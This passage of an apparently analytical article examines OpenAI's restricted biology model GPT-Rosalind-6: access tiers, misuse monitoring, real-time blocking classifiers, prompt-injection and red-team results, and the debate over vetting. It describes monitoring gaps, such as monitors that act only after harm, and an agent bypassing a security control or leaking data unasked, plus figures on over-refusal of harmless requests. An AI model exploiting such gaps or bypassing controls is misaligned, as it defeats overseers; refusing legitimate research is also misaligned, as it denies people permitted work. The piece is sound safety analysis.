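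The tiers let OpenAI offer a more closely monitored product to many customers and more permissive ones to fewer. They are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's September promise that all eligible organisations would continue to get the latest Rosalind models as they came out. Version 6 came out seven weeks later, and OpenAI describes it on its help page as available to "a limited set of approved Research organizations".

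Those organisations can use the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in the Work part of ChatGPT, but not in the ordinary Chat tab. API access requires separate approval and is only for internal tools. OpenAI does not offer the model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models. This probably makes monitoring simpler, because requests go directly to OpenAI.

In Enterprise workspaces, GPT-Rosalind-6 starts with a two-week preview for administrators, even if the organisation already has Research approval. During the preview, staff cannot use the model until an administrator turns it on. Administrators can also decide in advance who will have access after the preview.

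### Refusals, monitoring and revocation

OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons and monitors approved customers for misuse. The most detailed public description of this monitoring is in the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card, which lists automated classifiers, account-level or organisation-level warning signs, information from customers and, where available, specialist review.

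OpenAI checks whether each customer's use of the model matches the purpose it approved. A series of questions about growing a respiratory virus might be routine from a vaccine company but odd from a company that had applied to study an inherited muscle disease. OpenAI also looks for unresolved security problems and changes in who is using the model. When it finds a problem, it can ask the customer for information, monitor more closely, narrow access, require the customer to fix its controls, or revoke access.

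How much OpenAI can see depends partly on the customer's data arrangements. Some API customers have "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI developed for these customers. The existing safeguards judged each request separately. The new system automatically looks for suspicious patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI a limited signal about the type of activity, without revealing the content.

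OpenAI expects a malicious user in biology to need help with many steps, some of which might look innocent on their own, so it is important to look across requests. But when OpenAI receives only a signal, the customer has to investigate using its own records, which works poorly if the person responsible for the misuse also runs the investigation. Approval for GPT-Rosalind does not by itself turn on zero data retention, so the depth of monitoring may vary between customers.

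### Whether anything blocks an answer in real time

OpenAI can revoke a user's access after misuse, but the user keeps any answers already received. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had no automated monitors to block unsafe answers as it produced them. Neither Infobae's account of the addendum nor OpenAI's help page makes clear whether GPT-Rosalind-6 has them.

GPT-6 Astra does have real-time blocking, which OpenAI describes in the Astra card. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model rates the answer's risk and blocks it if it is too dangerous. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read Astra's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a worrying pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it.

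OpenAI has to train these internal classifiers separately for each model because patterns of activity differ between models. GPT-Rosalind-6 has Astra's weights, so Astra's classifiers should work on it with little adjustment. The cost of training is therefore a weaker reason to leave them out than it would have been for version 5.5, which had its own weights.

However, OpenAI could not sensibly keep Astra's blocking rules unchanged, because they also restrict help with dual-use laboratory work, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. A vaccine laboratory may have applied for access to GPT-Rosalind-6 to get that help.

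A likely compromise is to block only the most dangerous answers. OpenAI does this in Trusted Access for Biology Research, a separate programme that gives vetted organisations fuller biological answers from its general models. The programme allows some dual-use help but still monitors and blocks the highest-risk requests. If GPT-Rosalind-6 works the same way, it has a safeguard that version 5.5 lacked.

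### The cybersecurity and self-improvement ratings

Like Astra, GPT-Rosalind-6 is rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI first raised the possibility of that rating on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

A model can qualify as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

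In the Astra card, OpenAI considers both the risk of a malicious user and the risk of a model taking a harmful action nobody requested. The second risk applies even at a laboratory where every user is honest. A model working through a company's files could send confidential data to the wrong place or bypass a security control to finish a task.

OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when the model uses tools, and can automatically pause or end a conversation if it detects a serious problem. The monitor runs alongside the model and does not approve each step in advance, so the model may cause harm before the monitor intervenes. On some API requests, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

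OpenAI says this monitoring covers all of Astra's tool use outside the company. It probably also applies to GPT-Rosalind-6, which runs mainly in products built around tools, but Infobae does not mention it. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 kept the cybersecurity refusals of the general model it was based on, and version 6 probably does too. Approval for biology work should not give users access to help with hacking, because OpenAI runs a separate programme for security researchers with its own entry requirements.

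The Critical rating also led OpenAI to tighten security around the weights, including by encrypting saved copies and restricting staff access to them. This also protects GPT-Rosalind-6, because anyone who stole Astra's weights would have the restricted biology model too and could try to remove its refusals without applying for access.

Astra did not reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. In one of OpenAI's five tests, the model had to find the causes of 41 real bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days to solve. It found 32 of them (78.05%), below OpenAI's threshold for that test. There is no reason to expect a different rating for GPT-Rosalind-6.

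### Safeguards with published results

Most of the published results concern Astra. OpenAI measured how safely the model responds to biological requests, with the outer layers of protection switched off. SecureBio ran its BioTIER test on a version of Astra with safeguards. The table gives both sets of results, as OpenAI reports them in the Astra card.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
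| Safe responses to severe requests (OpenAI) | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Safe responses to dual-use requests (OpenAI) | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless requests not refused (OpenAI) | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Requests refused that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed (SecureBio) | 99% | 95.3% |

In both tests, Astra was safer than Sol on risky requests but declined slightly more harmless ones. OpenAI's results look much better than SecureBio's, even though SecureBio tested a version with safeguards. The most likely reason is that the two organisations differ on which requests the model should refuse. SecureBio includes general dual-use research among these, and some of the answers it counts as failures may be fairly harmless. SecureBio itself notes that non-refusals vary substantially in risk.

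The results for severe requests should carry over to GPT-Rosalind-6 if OpenAI did not change how the model handles them. The dual-use results should not carry over, because OpenAI made the model more willing to answer those requests. If GPT-Rosalind-6 scored as well as Astra on the dual-use measure, it would probably disappoint the laboratories that applied for it.

OpenAI also tested Astra against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a document or web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. This should help a research model that reads papers and databases from many sources.

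Four private companies tried to get past Astra's safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. They tested the model together with its outer protections, so their result is less relevant to GPT-Rosalind-6 if OpenAI has removed some of those protections for approved customers.

The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card contains no comparable evidence for the vetting itself. It does not report how many applicants OpenAI rejected, how often monitoring raised a concern or how many customers lost access. Those figures would be hard to interpret anyway, since few revocations could mean either that customers behaved well or that OpenAI missed misuse.

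### The argument over vetting

OpenAI's main argument for vetting is that broad restrictions obstruct legitimate research. Such obstruction does occur, since Astra refused nearly three in ten of the biorisk questions. When OpenAI knows an applicant's institution and purpose, it can answer questions from a vaccine laboratory that it would decline from an anonymous user.

People who work on defence have particular reason to want fewer refusals. Fourth Eon Biosecurity develops software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its co-founder Gary Abel told OpenAI that the company was excited to test GPT-Rosalind on analysing sequences and assessing threats, which requires constant questions about dangerous sequences. Shankar Sundaram of Lawrence Livermore hopes that AI tools will help scientists identify stronger candidates for countermeasures. Abel and Sundaram are not neutral judges, because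 they are partners whom OpenAI quoted in its announcement. SecureBio also favours answering some dual-use questions for verified researchers.

Vetting also makes users easier to hold to account. Someone banned from an ordinary account may be able to open another, but a laboratory has a legal identity, a contract and a reputation to protect, and OpenAI can ask it to explain suspicious activity. These pressures work less well on a person within the laboratory who is willing to get caught.

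OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in the Astra card, which includes insiders in its analysis of biological threats. An insider at an approved laboratory does not have to get past the vetting and may already have the practical skills that novices lack. OpenAI worries less about a single dangerous answer because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated help. That reasoning fits a novice better than a trained virologist, who might need only a few answers and so give the monitors less to detect. But the virologist also knows more to begin with, so the model may add less.

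Stolen accounts are another danger, which OpenAI discusses in its analysis of cyber threats. In its cybersecurity programme, approved access raised Astra's completion rate on simulated attack exercises from 7.4% to 76.9%. Someone who stole an approved account would get the same benefit without being reviewed.

OpenAI requires individual members of that programme to turn on extra account security. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, it instead required customers to maintain their own strong controls, so protection depended more on how well each customer ran them.

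Another objection is that OpenAI judges its own safeguards. It writes the entry requirements, reviews the applicants, monitors the customers and decides whether these safeguards are enough. Its Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and in November OpenAI said that such decisions "may be reviewed" with that group. The group and the board committee above it are real checks, but both are inside the organisation. OpenAI also has a financial interest in approving customers because it charges for GPT-Rosalind, at published prices that took effect on 5 October.

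OpenAI withholds some details of its safeguards because they could help attackers. That is a good reason, but the secrecy prevents the public from checking the company's reasoning. Outside testers with private access can check some of it, as SecureBio did when it found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra did not refuse some requests it should have. OpenAI has also shown its biological threat scenarios to selected outsiders for comment. It could give an independent reviewer similar access to a sample of GPT-Rosalind applications and misuse investigations, without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

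The objections are strongest when vetting is the main safeguard, as it was for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Real-time blocking of the few requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse for almost everyone would hardly disrupt legitimate laboratories, and it would offer some protection when the person asking is an insider or has stolen an account.
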